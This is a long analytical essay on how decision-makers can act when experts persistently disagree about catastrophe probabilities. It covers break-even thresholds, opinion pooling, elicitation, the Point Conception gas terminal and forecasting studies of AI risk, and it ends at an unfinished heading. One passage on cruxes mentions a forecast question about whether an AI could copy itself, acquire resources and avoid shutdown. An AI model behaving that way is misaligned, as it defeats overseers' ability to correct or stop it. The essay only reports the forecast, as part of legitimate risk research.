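# Deciding and acting when experts persistently disagree about a catastrophe

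## The decision problem and a running example

Experts often disagree about how likely a possible catastrophe is. Many of these disagreements shrink once the experts compare notes, but in some cases they read the same data, hear out each other's arguments, and still hold probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A gap that remains after this exchange is a persistent disagreement. A minister, regulator or company board must still decide whether to pay for protection. Statisticians, decision theorists and scholars of risk regulation have developed methods for making this decision, but these methods can lead to opposite choices from the same figures.

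Gaps this large occur in practice. In *What to Do When the Experts Disagree*, Stoto (1982) examined a proposed liquefied natural gas terminal at Point Conception in California. The main danger was that leaking gas could form a flammable cloud, drift over a populated area and ignite. Two consulting firms estimated the yearly probability of an accident with ten or more deaths. Arthur D. Little, working for the state's utility commission, put it at about one in 100 million. Science Applications, working for the company that wanted to build the terminal, put it about 450 times lower. More recently, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from artificial intelligence. The worried group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group,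 mostly generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 0.12%.

### Why the decision cannot wait for agreement

Waiting for experts to agree about a rare catastrophe may take forever. As Stoto points out, many years without an accident provide little evidence about the size of a small probability. A decade without an accident is almost equally likely whether the yearly risk is one in a million or one in a billion. At Point Conception there was no accident record at all, because nobody had built the terminal yet. Stoto favoured running an experiment when it could settle part of the question, as it sometimes can. But he thought it more likely that officials would have to decide while still uncertain, often at short notice and with no chance to collect new data.

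Doing nothing in the meantime is also a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a doctor, Laksha, who must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues lean different ways, and everyone agrees that it is a close call. She should probably suspend judgment about which treatment is better, but she still has to treat the patient. If she spends days looking into the case, the patient goes without surgery for those days, so she has in effect chosen. Similarly, if we postpone a precaution against a catastrophe to study the risk further, we go without it during that time. The delay may be worthwhile if the study will soon settle something, but somebody has to judge that it is.

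"What should I believe?" is a different question from "what should I do?" because I can believe a claim, disbelieve it, suspend judgment or hold some degree of belief in between, but I must either take a given action or not take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a philosopher can restate a dispute over an action as a dispute over whether "we should do this" is true. We would still have to choose whether to act.

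The two questions also need different inputs. What to believe depends on the evidence, while what to do also depends on what the precaution costs and how bad the catastrophe would be, and experts have no special standing on those two matters. In Stoto's view, engineers and scientists are better than other people at telling others how safe a facility is, but no better at deciding whether it is safe enough. A decision-maker can therefore know exactly what to believe and still not know what to do. More usefully, the right action is sometimes clear even though nobody has settled what to believe.

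To rely only on the best expert, the decision-maker would first have to work out who that is. The encyclopedia lists evidence, ability, background knowledge, time spent and bias among the things that affect how well a person can judge, and one expert may be stronger on some of these and weaker on others. According to Stoto, track records do not help much when the experts' job has been to estimate very small probabilities.

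### The safeguard example

A made-up case with round numbers makes it easier to compare the methods. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A safeguard removes the risk entirely but causes a loss of 20 units. The units could be money, lives or an index of harm, provided the decision-maker is willing to multiply them by probabilities.

A person's credence in a claim is the probability, from 0 to 1, that they give it. The expected loss from going without the safeguard is the person's credence in the catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss. Someone with a credence of 5% has an expected loss of 50 units, which is more than the safeguard's cost of 20, and should buy it. Someone with a credence of 1% has an expected loss of 10 and should not. The expected loss equals the safeguard's cost at a credence of 20/1,000, or 2%, which is called the break-even probability. In general,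 a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth buying when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L.

The rule has a long history in weather forecasting, where it is called the cost-loss model. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, apply it to the choice between releasing a possibly faulty answer and sending it for human review. If the chance of a fault is 30%, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%.

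Five experts, A to E, have shared their evidence and argued it through. They end up here:

| Expert | Credence in the catastrophe | Expected loss without the safeguard | Better choice on that credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.1 | Go without |
| B | 0.1% | 1 | Go without |
| C | 0.5% | 5 | Go without |
| D | 1% | 10 | Go without |
| E | 20% | 200 | Buy |

E's credence is 2,000 times A's. Any of the five experts could easily decide alone, but the person who has to listen to all of them will find it hard.

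### Five methods and two answers

One approach is to combine the five credences into a single probability and compare it with 2%. Statisticians call the combining step opinion pooling, and according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), two pooling methods are by far the most studied.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities. With equal weights it is (0.01 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 20)/5, or 4.3%. That is more than double the break-even probability, so a decision-maker who relies on the linear pool buys the safeguard.

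The geometric pool, which many authors call logarithmic, instead takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so E's 20% becomes 0.25 and D's 1% becomes about 0.0101. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the fifth root of the product of the five experts' odds, which is 0.00418. With unequal weights, they are the product of each expert's odds raised to the power of that expert's weight. Pooled odds of 0.00418 correspond to a probability of 0.00418/1.00418, or 0.42%. A decision-maker who relies on the geometric pool goes without.

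*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) defines the geometric pool using probabilities rather than odds, which gives the same number after rescaling. The geometric average of the five probabilities of catastrophe is 0.40%, and that of the five probabilities of no catastrophe is 95.3%. These add up to only 95.7%, so we scale both up to total 100%, and the probability of catastrophe becomes 0.42%.

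The two pools are far apart because they average on different scales. E's 20% dominates an ordinary average of the probabilities, and the difference between A and C barely affects it. The geometric pool amounts to an ordinary average of the log-odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, and on that scale the step from 0.01% to 0.1% counts about as much as the step from 0.1% to 1%. Stoto gives a more extreme example with two estimates, one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million. Their arithmetic average is about one in 20,000, fifty times their geometric average of one in a million.

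The median is simpler than either pool. It is C's credence of 0.5%, which is below the break-even probability of 2%. The decision-maker can also skip pooling and ask each expert for a recommendation, which gives a vote of four to one against buying. The median and the vote agree because, when an odd number of experts share one break-even probability, a majority favours buying exactly when the middle credence exceeds it.

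All of these methods discard the spread. The alternative is to keep the credible probabilities as a set, called the range, which in this example runs from 0.01% to 20%. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that certainly has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. If asked how confident they are that a star will come up, a player could reasonably say one in six, since only one star is certain. If asked whether a star could come up, they could reasonably say four in six, since that includes the three possible stars. The gap comes from ignorance of the die, not from the randomness of the roll, and a single probability would hide it.

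A person who does not know which probabilities to use faces what decision theorists call ambiguity. (Writers on risk governance use the word for legitimate disagreement about what the evidence means or what is acceptable.) Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options that avoid it. In the example, the safeguard has no ambiguity because it costs 20 whichever expert is right. Going without it has an expected loss of anywhere from 0.1 to 200, depending on which expert is right.

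Under the maxmin rule, which works directly on the range, the decision-maker evaluates each action on the view least favourable to it and chooses the one with the lowest expected loss. Buying costs 20 on every view. Going without is worst on E's view, where the expected loss is 200, so the decision-maker buys.

| Method | What it yields | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 4.3% | Buy |
| Geometric pool | 0.42% | Go without |
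| Median | 0.5% | Go without |
| Vote | 4 to 1 against | Go without |
| Maxmin rule | Worst expected loss of 200 against 20 | Buy |

The experts' probabilities and the costs are the same in every row of this table, so the answers differ only because of the method. The method also determines how much influence E has. With the other four probabilities fixed, E could lower their estimate from 20% to about 8.4% and the linear pool would still exceed 2%. For the geometric pool to exceed 2%, E's estimate would have to be above 99.8%.

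### When the disagreement is harmless

The disagreement doesn't affect the choice if every credible credence lies on the same side of the break-even probability. All five methods then lead to the same choice, so this is worth checking before arguing about methods. Stoto gives a practical version of this check, in which analysts could stop if every risk assessment within the range of uncertainty would lead to the same decision, and could otherwise look for more information.

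The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to its importance. Without E, the panel's credences still span a factor of a hundred, from 0.01% to 1%, but all four remaining experts would go without the safeguard, so settling their differences would not change the decision. D and E differ by only a factor of twenty, but their disagreement matters because the 2% threshold lies between their credences.

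Whether the experts and the methods disagree depends on the safeguard's price. If it cost less than 0.1 units, even A would buy it, and if it cost more than 200, even E would not. Between these prices the experts disagree, but the methods may still agree. At a price of 3, for instance, A and B would not buy the safeguard, but all five methods lead to buying it. The methods disagree only at prices between about 4 and 200, and the example's price of 20 is well within that range.

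The choice of pooling method matters especially for catastrophes. Tammet and colleagues compared pooling formulas in simulations with two sources of information. Four formulas, including the average and the geometric pool, led to the same choices and costs when the break-even probability was 50%, but not when it was 20%. In a setting where the right formula multiplies the two sources' odds, a mismatched pool had an average cost per decision 0.182 above that of perfect foresight, compared with a minimum of 0.165, on a scale where the full loss is 1. That penalty is modest, and the setting is artificial, with only two sources. But a precaution against a catastrophe tends to have a break-even probability far below 50%, because the loss is so large compared with the cost. In the safeguard example, too, both pools would lead to the same choice at 50%, but they conflict at 2%.

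The test's one weakness is that it covers only the views that somebody thought to collect. Even on the higher of the two consultants' estimates for Point Conception, an extra measure that ruled out a ten-death accident for a year would be justified only if it cost less than a hundred-millionth of the loss. A 450-fold disagreement would therefore make no difference to the decision on most measures. But Stoto warned that a new expert's estimate might well fall outside the range between the first two. He then asked two colleagues who knew the reports well for their own judgments. These were substantially higher than the figures he had got by combining the consultants' estimates, partly because his colleagues had counted sabotage.

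### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the safeguard removes all of the risk, which real safeguards rarely do. If it removed only half, it would prevent half as much expected loss, so the break-even probability would double to 4%, just below the linear pool's 4.3%. If it removed 40% of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 5%, and the linear pool would no longer justify buying the safeguard. E would still recommend it as long as it removed at least a tenth of the risk.

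It also assumes that everyone measures the loss the same way. Suppose one of the affected groups thinks the catastrophe would be ten times as bad, a loss of 10,000. That group's break-even probability is 0.2%, so the geometric pool, the median and the vote all switch to favouring buying. Observers could easily mistake the resulting disagreement for one about probabilities, although the group may accept all the experts' figures.

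Finally, the decision-maker chooses once and cannot revisit the choice. They cannot buy half a safeguard now, wait a year for better evidence, or drop the safeguard if the danger turns out to be small. Most real precautions allow at least one of these, and the option to change course later can be worth more than a better average of the experts' views today.

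## Eliciting the experts' views and finding what divides them

The safeguard example takes the five experts' estimates as given. A real decision-maker has to collect them, and a careless questionnaire can make experts seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose D's 1% was the chance of the catastrophe in a single year, while E's 20% was the chance over twenty years. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 18% over twenty years, so D and E would hold almost the same view.

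### Experts who answered different questions

Something like this happened at Point Conception. The two consulting firms and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission each assessed the proposed gas terminal, and Stoto compared the three studies to see why they differed. The commission counted only accidents to ships, while the firms also counted accidents during transfer and storage. Science Applications assumed larger ships and more storage tanks than the others did. It also counted 90 people as close enough to be at risk, while the commission counted 15. The studies also reported different measures of risk. Arthur D. Little gave the yearly chance of an accident with ten or more casualties, while the commission gave expected deaths and the chance of death per exposed person.

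Stoto calls such differences spurious because they could exist even if everyone agreed about the risk in any given situation. They are hard to remove afterwards because the analysts would usually have to redo the calculations almost from scratch. Correcting for them could also either narrow or widen the gap between estimates. Science Applications assumed larger ships and more tanks than Arthur D. Little did, which should have raised its estimate, but its estimate was still far lower. If the firms had made the same assumptions about ships and tanks, their estimates might have been even further apart.

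Other differences were real. All three teams used the same data on small spills, but two of them concluded that a gas cloud travels further in lighter wind, and Science Applications concluded the opposite. Nobody had data on the chance that a person caught in the cloud would ignite it, so the commission guessed 0.0025 and Science Applications guessed 0.1. The teams disagreed most, by far, about the chance of a ship collision. If they had agreed on the question beforehand, it would have been easier to see that collisions most needed study.

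### Running the elicitation

The organiser first defines the event precisely enough that nobody could later dispute whether it had happened. The definition needs a threshold of harm, a cause, an end date and a list of background assumptions, such as whether to count sabotage. It must also be clear whether the experts are predicting the event itself or something else, such as what other people will later say about it. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post for its expert panel, after readers noticed a confusion between the two.

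Next, the organiser recruits experts from rival schools. Stoto recommends commissioning several studies at once from people with different technical backgrounds and policy views, partly because they will think of different dangers. For example, Science Applications considered an earthquake that ruptured several tanks together but ignored storm waves, while Arthur D. Little considered storm waves but not such an earthquake. However, such a panel cannot show how common each view is among experts, because the organiser chose the mix.

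Each expert then writes down a probability and the reasons for it before seeing anyone else's. The organiser circulates the reasons without names, and the experts estimate again. This is roughly the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963. Researchers still use it, and Saeri (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports a three-round version with 272 experts. Stoto objects that Delphi aims at consensus, so it is a poor way to find out how widely views range. He mentions an alternative in which the experts see each other's reasoning but not each other's numbers. That seems better suited to persistent disagreement, because any expert who changes an estimate must be responding to an argument. The organiser should keep the estimates from every round and the reasons for any change, and report the remaining gap as a finding.

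It's harder to decide how much of the analysis the experts should share. If they all estimate the inputs to one shared model, their answers are easy to compare, but any mistake in the model affects all of them. The Point Conception teams treated ship collisions and the spread of the gas cloud as independent. But in fog, collisions are presumably more likely and the cloud travels further, so the assumption made the risk look smaller than it was. Stoto suggests that experts could build their own models first and then estimate the inputs for each other's.

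Questions about very small probabilities need special wording. People tend to treat a tiny chance as zero until somebody asks about it, and then to overestimate it. They also misplace zeros. If A meant 0.01% but typed 0.00001%, the linear pool would still be 4.3%, but the geometric pool would fall from 0.42% to about 0.1%. The organiser can reduce such errors by asking for "one chance in how many?", showing the answer as a percentage too, and asking whether the event is more or less likely than some familiar rare event. They can also check answers to related questions against each other, since the chance over twenty years cannot be lower than the chance over one. Breaking the event into steps also helps, as long as each probability is conditional on the steps before it. For the gas terminal, this means estimating the wind on days when ships collide.

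### Finding the source of a gap

After the second round, the organiser can try to find out why the experts still differ. If they have read the question differently, asking each to classify a few borderline cases will usually reveal this, and the organiser can fix it by rewording the question and asking again. If they rely on different data, they can share it or collect more on whichever quantity matters most.

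If A puts her own inputs into E's model and gets an answer close to E's, their disagreement comes from their different causal models, and the next step is to test the part where the models differ. At Point Conception, that test might have been a larger spill experiment in different winds. Sometimes the experts share the data and understand each other's models but began with different assumptions about how the world works. New evidence may take decades to settle that kind of disagreement, so the decision-maker has to record it and choose a decision rule that allows for it.

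*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, similarly divides premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Moral premises shouldn't affect the probabilities experts give, but they can easily do so unnoticed if an expert reports a high number to express how much the outcome matters.

A question whose answer would change people's minds is known as a crux. To see how one works, let U be the catastrophe and C the event that a planned test of some component fails. A consistent person's present credence in U must equal the average of the credences they expect to have after the test:

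P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

Suppose D and E both say that they would move to 50% if the component failed and to 0.5% if it passed. D, who is at 1%, must put the probability of failure at about 1%, and E, who is at 20%, must put it at about 39%. They would agree after either result. The test would also settle for both of them whether to make the purchase, because 50% is far above the 2% break-even probability and 0.5% is below it.

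The same equation limits how likely a sceptic can think it is that their credence will rise a lot. Someone with a credence of 0.1% cannot consistently give themselves more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up above 1%. A sceptic who expects to change very little may therefore still be open-minded.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried harder than most to close such a gap. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with outstanding forecasting records) debated threats to humanity for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged enough with each other's arguments.

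The Institute tested that suspicion in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration. In this method, opponents work together under neutral moderators, describe each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The participants considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

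| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median credence at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median credence at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. The moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The sceptics' arguments explain at most part of the modest fall from 25% to 20%, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the reaction of governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, because in a closing survey each could summarise the other's best arguments well.

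The participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The organisers turned 33 into quick forecasting questions and examined four in more depth. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. A positive finding would have raised the median sceptic's credence in catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. Yet for the median pair of opponents, the expected effect of learning the answer was to narrow the gap between their credences only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Learning whether AI would speed up economic growth by 2030, a popular topic in public debate, had no value to the median member of either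 group.

These figures are for single questions, and several surprises together might have moved people further. The organisers also picked the participants for their disagreement, so the medians are not a survey of expert opinion. Still, the results suggest that most of the gap came from starting assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over a thousand years, the median probabilities for a broader set of very bad outcomes were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

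The gap between the groups also depended on the wording of the question. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%, so the ratio between them fell from about 170 to 32. One sceptic thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of this was 1% or 25%. On that view, the disagreement is harmless in the sense of the previous section.

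Judging adversarial collaborations only by whether the participants end up agreeing may be unfair. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, and 24% reported that they had not. Another 41% said it was complicated, often because each side had learned where its theory applied.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since moved to larger panels. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers 339 experts, and disagreement between them accounts for about half of the total variance in their forecasts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Institute's survey of May and June 2026, which asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress was slow up to 2030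 and at 10% if it was rapid. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be disagreement about the speed of progress, which people can observe much sooner. But even when they assumed the same speed of progress, the forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time. The superforecasters put the chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 70%, compared with the experts' 62%.

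### The credibility screen

A decision-maker cannot consider everyone's opinion, so they need credibility tests to determine whose views enter the range. These tests can settle the choice by themselves. If E fails them, the linear pool falls to 0.4% and all five methods lead to going without the safeguard. Anyone who dislikes the cost of the safeguard therefore has a motive to find fault with E. To guard against this, the decision-maker should fix the tests before collecting any estimates, and an assessor should apply them to the experts' written reasons with the names and numbers removed.

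Relevant knowledge is an obvious test for choosing experts, but it has limits. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing only for well-understood, local causal mechanisms. All forms of expertise are weakest when there is little relevant history and nobody understands the mechanism well, as with most unprecedented catastrophes. Requiring knowledge of some link in the causal chain is more reasonable than requiring expertise in the catastrophe as a whole. A strict demand for subject knowledge would also have put the sceptics in the AI collaboration at a predictable disadvantage, by removing nine of the eleven.

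Asking experts to state a mechanism is a fairer requirement if it applies to both sides. E should explain how the catastrophe would come about, and A should explain what would prevent it. Both should also be able to state the best-known objections to their view and answer them. Judging by the closing survey, most participants in the AI collaboration could at least state the objections, so this test probably excludes careless experts without favoring either camp.

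The results of testing experts' calibration on related questions depend heavily on which questions count as related, even though this seems the most objective test. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. On four measures of AI progress, however, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters only 9.7%. Simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend did better than individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A test of AI benchmarks would have favoured the more worried group, while a test of rare disasters over a few years without any would favour whoever gives the lowest probabilities.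 Organisers should choose the questions before they know the scores, and even then should use the scores to exclude only experts who clearly do badly.

### Cooke's performance weights

Roger Cooke's Classical Method goes further by giving experts who score better on test questions more weight on the real one. As Rae and Alexander describe it, the organiser first sets "seed" questions to which only the organiser knows the answers. The experts give a best estimate and an interval for each. If an expert's intervals are meant to contain the truth 90% of the time, about 18 out of 20 should do so, and an expert who manages only 10 is badly overconfident.

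In the safeguard example, such weights could easily reverse the decision. With equal weights, E counts for 20% of the linear pool. If E's weight fell below about 8% and the other four shared the rest equally, the pooled estimate would drop below 2% and the decision-maker would go without the safeguard.

Whether E should lose that weight depends on what the seed questions measure. Bolger and Rowe, two critics of the method, argue that the questions mostly measure skill at describing probabilities, so a well-calibrated person who knows little about the subject could outrank an overconfident expert. Cooke replies that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and that there's no reason to think calibration on the seed questions fails to carry over to the real question. Rae and Alexander note that the dispute was still open 25 years after Cooke first presented the method.

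Cooke may well be right about ordinary engineering quantities, but the case is much weaker for unprecedented catastrophes. With twenty seed questions, we can identify someone whose 90% intervals are far too narrow, but we learn almost nothing about whether that person's one-in-a-thousand estimates should be one in a hundred. To check that by counting, we would need thousands of comparable estimates with known outcomes. Seed questions also need answers that somebody already knows, and A and E may disagree about whether the future will resemble the cases where such answers exist.

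Evidence from the 2022 tournament fits this worry. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views about long-term risks, so weighting experts by past accuracy would have given little reason to prefer the high estimates or the low ones. This could change as longer-range questions resolve in 2030. For now, equal weights are a reasonable default among experts who pass the screen. Stoto cites a review in which Hogarth concluded that equal weights often perform well compared with weights based on self-ratings or past performance.

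## Preventing experts from distorting their estimates to steer the decision

In the safeguard example, E reports 20%. Suppose E really believes 5%, which is still above the 2% break-even probability and so justifies buying. If all five experts report honestly, the linear pool is only 1.3%, and the decision-maker doesn't buy the safeguard. E can work out that any report above 8.4% would lift the pool above 2%, so E reports 20% to get the decision E thinks is right.

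Expert E shares the decision-maker's goal of avoiding the larger expected loss. E is still tempted to distort the estimate, because E thinks the other four experts are wrong and the average gives them four-fifths of the weight.

### How far one expert can move an average

One expert can most easily manipulate a linear pool when protection is cheap relative to the possible loss. In an equally weighted panel of n experts, one who reports a probability of 100% brings the pool to at least 1/n, even if everyone else reports zero. The pool therefore reaches the break-even probability C/L whenever n is no larger than L/C. In the safeguard example, L/C is 1,000/20, so one expert can force the purchase in any panel of up to 50. The largest panel in which this works would be two if the break-even probability were 50%, and a million if it were one in a million.

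The sceptics have no similar power over the linear pool. If E honestly reports 20% and the other four all report zero, the pool falls only from 4.3% to 4%, and the decision-maker still buys. Both sides can manipulate the geometric pool. E could push it above 2% by reporting 99.9%, and A could then bring it back below 2% by reporting 0.006% instead of 0.01%. A single report of zero would reduce the pool to zero, unless another expert reported 100%.

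### What happens when everyone exaggerates

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean claims that the speaker can make without penalty and the listener can't verify. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) summarises the standard model, which Crawford and Sobel published in 1982. An expert knows the true state of the world, such as the severity of a hazard on a scale from 0 to 1, and sends a message to a decision-maker, who chooses how much protection to buy. Suppose the expert always wants somewhat more protection than the decision-maker does. If the decision-maker took messages at face value, the expert would overstate the hazard. The decision-maker would then learn to discount the messages, giving the expert a reason to overstate further.

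Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing its approach. They found that the expert can credibly convey only which of a limited number of intervals the hazard falls into. The decision-maker might believe "high" or "low" but not "0.37". The messages can become more precise as the two sides' interests get closer. There is also always an equilibrium in which the decision-maker ignores the expert, who therefore has no reason to say anything informative.

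Valsecchi describes several ways to get more information from experts who have a stake in the decision. Consulting the same expert repeatedly helps if the truth comes out after each round, because the expert then has a reputation to protect, but the truth rarely comes out this way with catastrophes. It is easier to consult experts with opposite biases. Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied two experts who know the truth and speak in turn. They found that the decision-maker never learns everything, but always gains from hearing both experts if their biases are opposite. This is another reason to recruit experts from rival schools of thought.

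In the cheap-talk model, the expert and the decision-maker agree about what any piece of evidence would show, but people who persistently disagree often don't. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) studies people who share the same goals and attitude to risk but hold stubbornly different beliefs. The group averages its members' reported probabilities of two states of the world, then divides its wealth between two assets, each of which pays out in only one state. Under the paper's assumptions, the best division matches the probabilities, so a group that gives a state a 30% chance puts 30% of its wealth in the asset that pays out in that state. Each member therefore wants the average to equal their own belief.

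Suppose two members believe 10% and 30%. Honest reports would average 20%. The first member wants a lower average and reports 0%, and the second reports 60% to bring the average up to 30%. The first can't report less than 0%, so the average stays at 30%. If the two believed 30% and 80%, they would report 0% and 100%, and the average would be 50%. The average always ends up at the median of the two beliefs and 50%. An organiser who sees reports at opposite extremes therefore can't conclude that the beliefs are equally far apart.

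With n members, the average ends up at the median of their n beliefs and the fixed numbers 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. For five experts, the fixed numbers are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If E believes 5% and the others hold their usual views, the median of the nine numbers is 5%. The four sceptics report zero and E reports 25%, so the average is 5%, as E wanted. Whenever all five experts believe the probability is below 20%, gaming raises the average to the highest belief on the panel. A decision-maker who thinks the average is a moderate compromise could therefore be following the most worried expert in effect.

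The model assumes that the experts know each other's beliefs. This is a strong assumption in general, but it is more realistic once a panel has circulated its members' estimates, so organisers have a reason to circulate only their arguments.

### Rules that remove the incentive

An aggregation rule is strategy-proof if no expert can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategy-proof when the experts have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a favourite value for the combined probability and likes the result less the further it is from that value in either direction.

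Suppose E's favourite value is 5% and the median is C's 0.5%. If E reports 20% or 100%, the median doesn't move, because E was already above it. If E reports less than 0.5%, the median can only fall, which E doesn't want. The same reasoning applies in reverse to A, and C already has the result C wants.

Other strategy-proof rules are more cautious than the median. Moulin showed in 1980 that a decision-maker can add fixed "phantom" reports to the real ones and take the median of the combined set without giving anyone a reason to lie. On the five-expert panel, adding two phantom reports of 100% makes the result the second-highest real estimate, and adding four makes it the highest. For a yes-or-no purchase, choosing the number of phantoms means deciding in advance whether three experts, two or one must put the probability above 2%. A decision-maker who fears missing a real warning can require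 fewer than a majority, but a quota of one lets any expert who wants the safeguard for other reasons trigger the purchase alone.

These rules don't work for every decision. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule that can produce every outcome is to let one person dictate. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options. It also doesn't apply to options on a single scale, such as no safeguard, half a safeguard and a full one, if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite point on the scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. It probably does apply to a choice among redesigning a plant, moving it and evacuating its neighbours.

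Splitting the catastrophe into several levels of severity may cause similar trouble. Chambers and colleagues report that the median works with two states, but that nobody knows whether any acceptable strategy-proof rule exists in their setting with three or more. They do show that any such rule must leave the combined view unchanged when some experts move part of the way towards it. The linear pool does not meet this requirement. When E moves halfway from 20% to the pool's 4.3%, the pool drops to about 2.8%.

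### Why paying for accuracy is not enough

The usual way to encourage honest forecasts is to reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they really believe. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes b and reports r expects a penalty of

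b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = b(1 − b) + (r − b)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when r equals b. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, anyone who thought the event had less than a 50% chance would do best to report zero. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* that the same issue arises when experts earn influence rather than money. Organisers who weight experts by past accuracy should therefore use a proper score.

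But a proper score works only if forecasters care about nothing except the score. Suppose E, who believes 5%, cares about losses as much as the decision-maker does. The safeguard is worth 30 units to E, the expected loss of 50 it prevents minus its cost of 20. Raising the report from 5% to 8.4% increases E's expected penalty by only about 0.0011 of the maximum penalty. To deter E, the maximum penalty would have to be about 26,000 units, or 26 times the damage from the catastrophe.

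The outcome may also depend on the decision. If the decision-maker buys the safeguard and it works, nobody finds out whether the catastrophe would have happened without it. E can therefore avoid being proved wrong by exaggerating enough to get the safeguard bought. Othman and Sandholm gave this problem its first formal treatment, and Chen and Kash extended their work. One proposed solution is for the decision-maker to randomly go without the safeguard 1% of the time, even when the estimates favour buying it, and to multiply the score by 100 when that happens. This corrects the incentive on average for experts who have no stake in the decision, but a government using it would have to leave people unprotected at random.

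Finally, nobody is likely to pay forecasters after a large enough catastrophe. If E's score counts only when the catastrophe doesn't happen, the expected penalty is (1 − b)r², which E minimizes by reporting zero. E's interest in the safeguard pushes the report up instead, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) offers a partial remedy for experts with a stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier's "compensation rule" pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. If booking the hall is worth 5 units to the forecaster, the mayor deducts 5 units from the fee whenever she books it. The forecaster's total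 payoff then equals the score, whichever venue she chooses. Boutilier proves that only rules of this form make honesty optimal.

The forecaster may refuse to take part on those terms, so the mayor may have to raise the fee, in the worst case by the largest difference that her decision could make to the forecaster. She also has to know how much the forecaster stands to gain. If she knows each possible gain only to within a range 3 units wide, the forecaster may still gain up to 6 units by misreporting. The harm to the mayor can still be small, because the forecaster is most tempted to misreport near the break-even probability, where she has little to lose from either choice. Boutilier also considers keeping the break-even probability secret, which weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

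Compensation rules could work when a consultant has a modest commercial interest and everyone will see the outcome. They are much less useful with E, who gains protection from the catastrophe through the safeguard. The deductions would have to be on the scale of the catastrophe, and the decision-maker would still need to observe what would have happened without the safeguard.

### Evidence that experts overstate and understate

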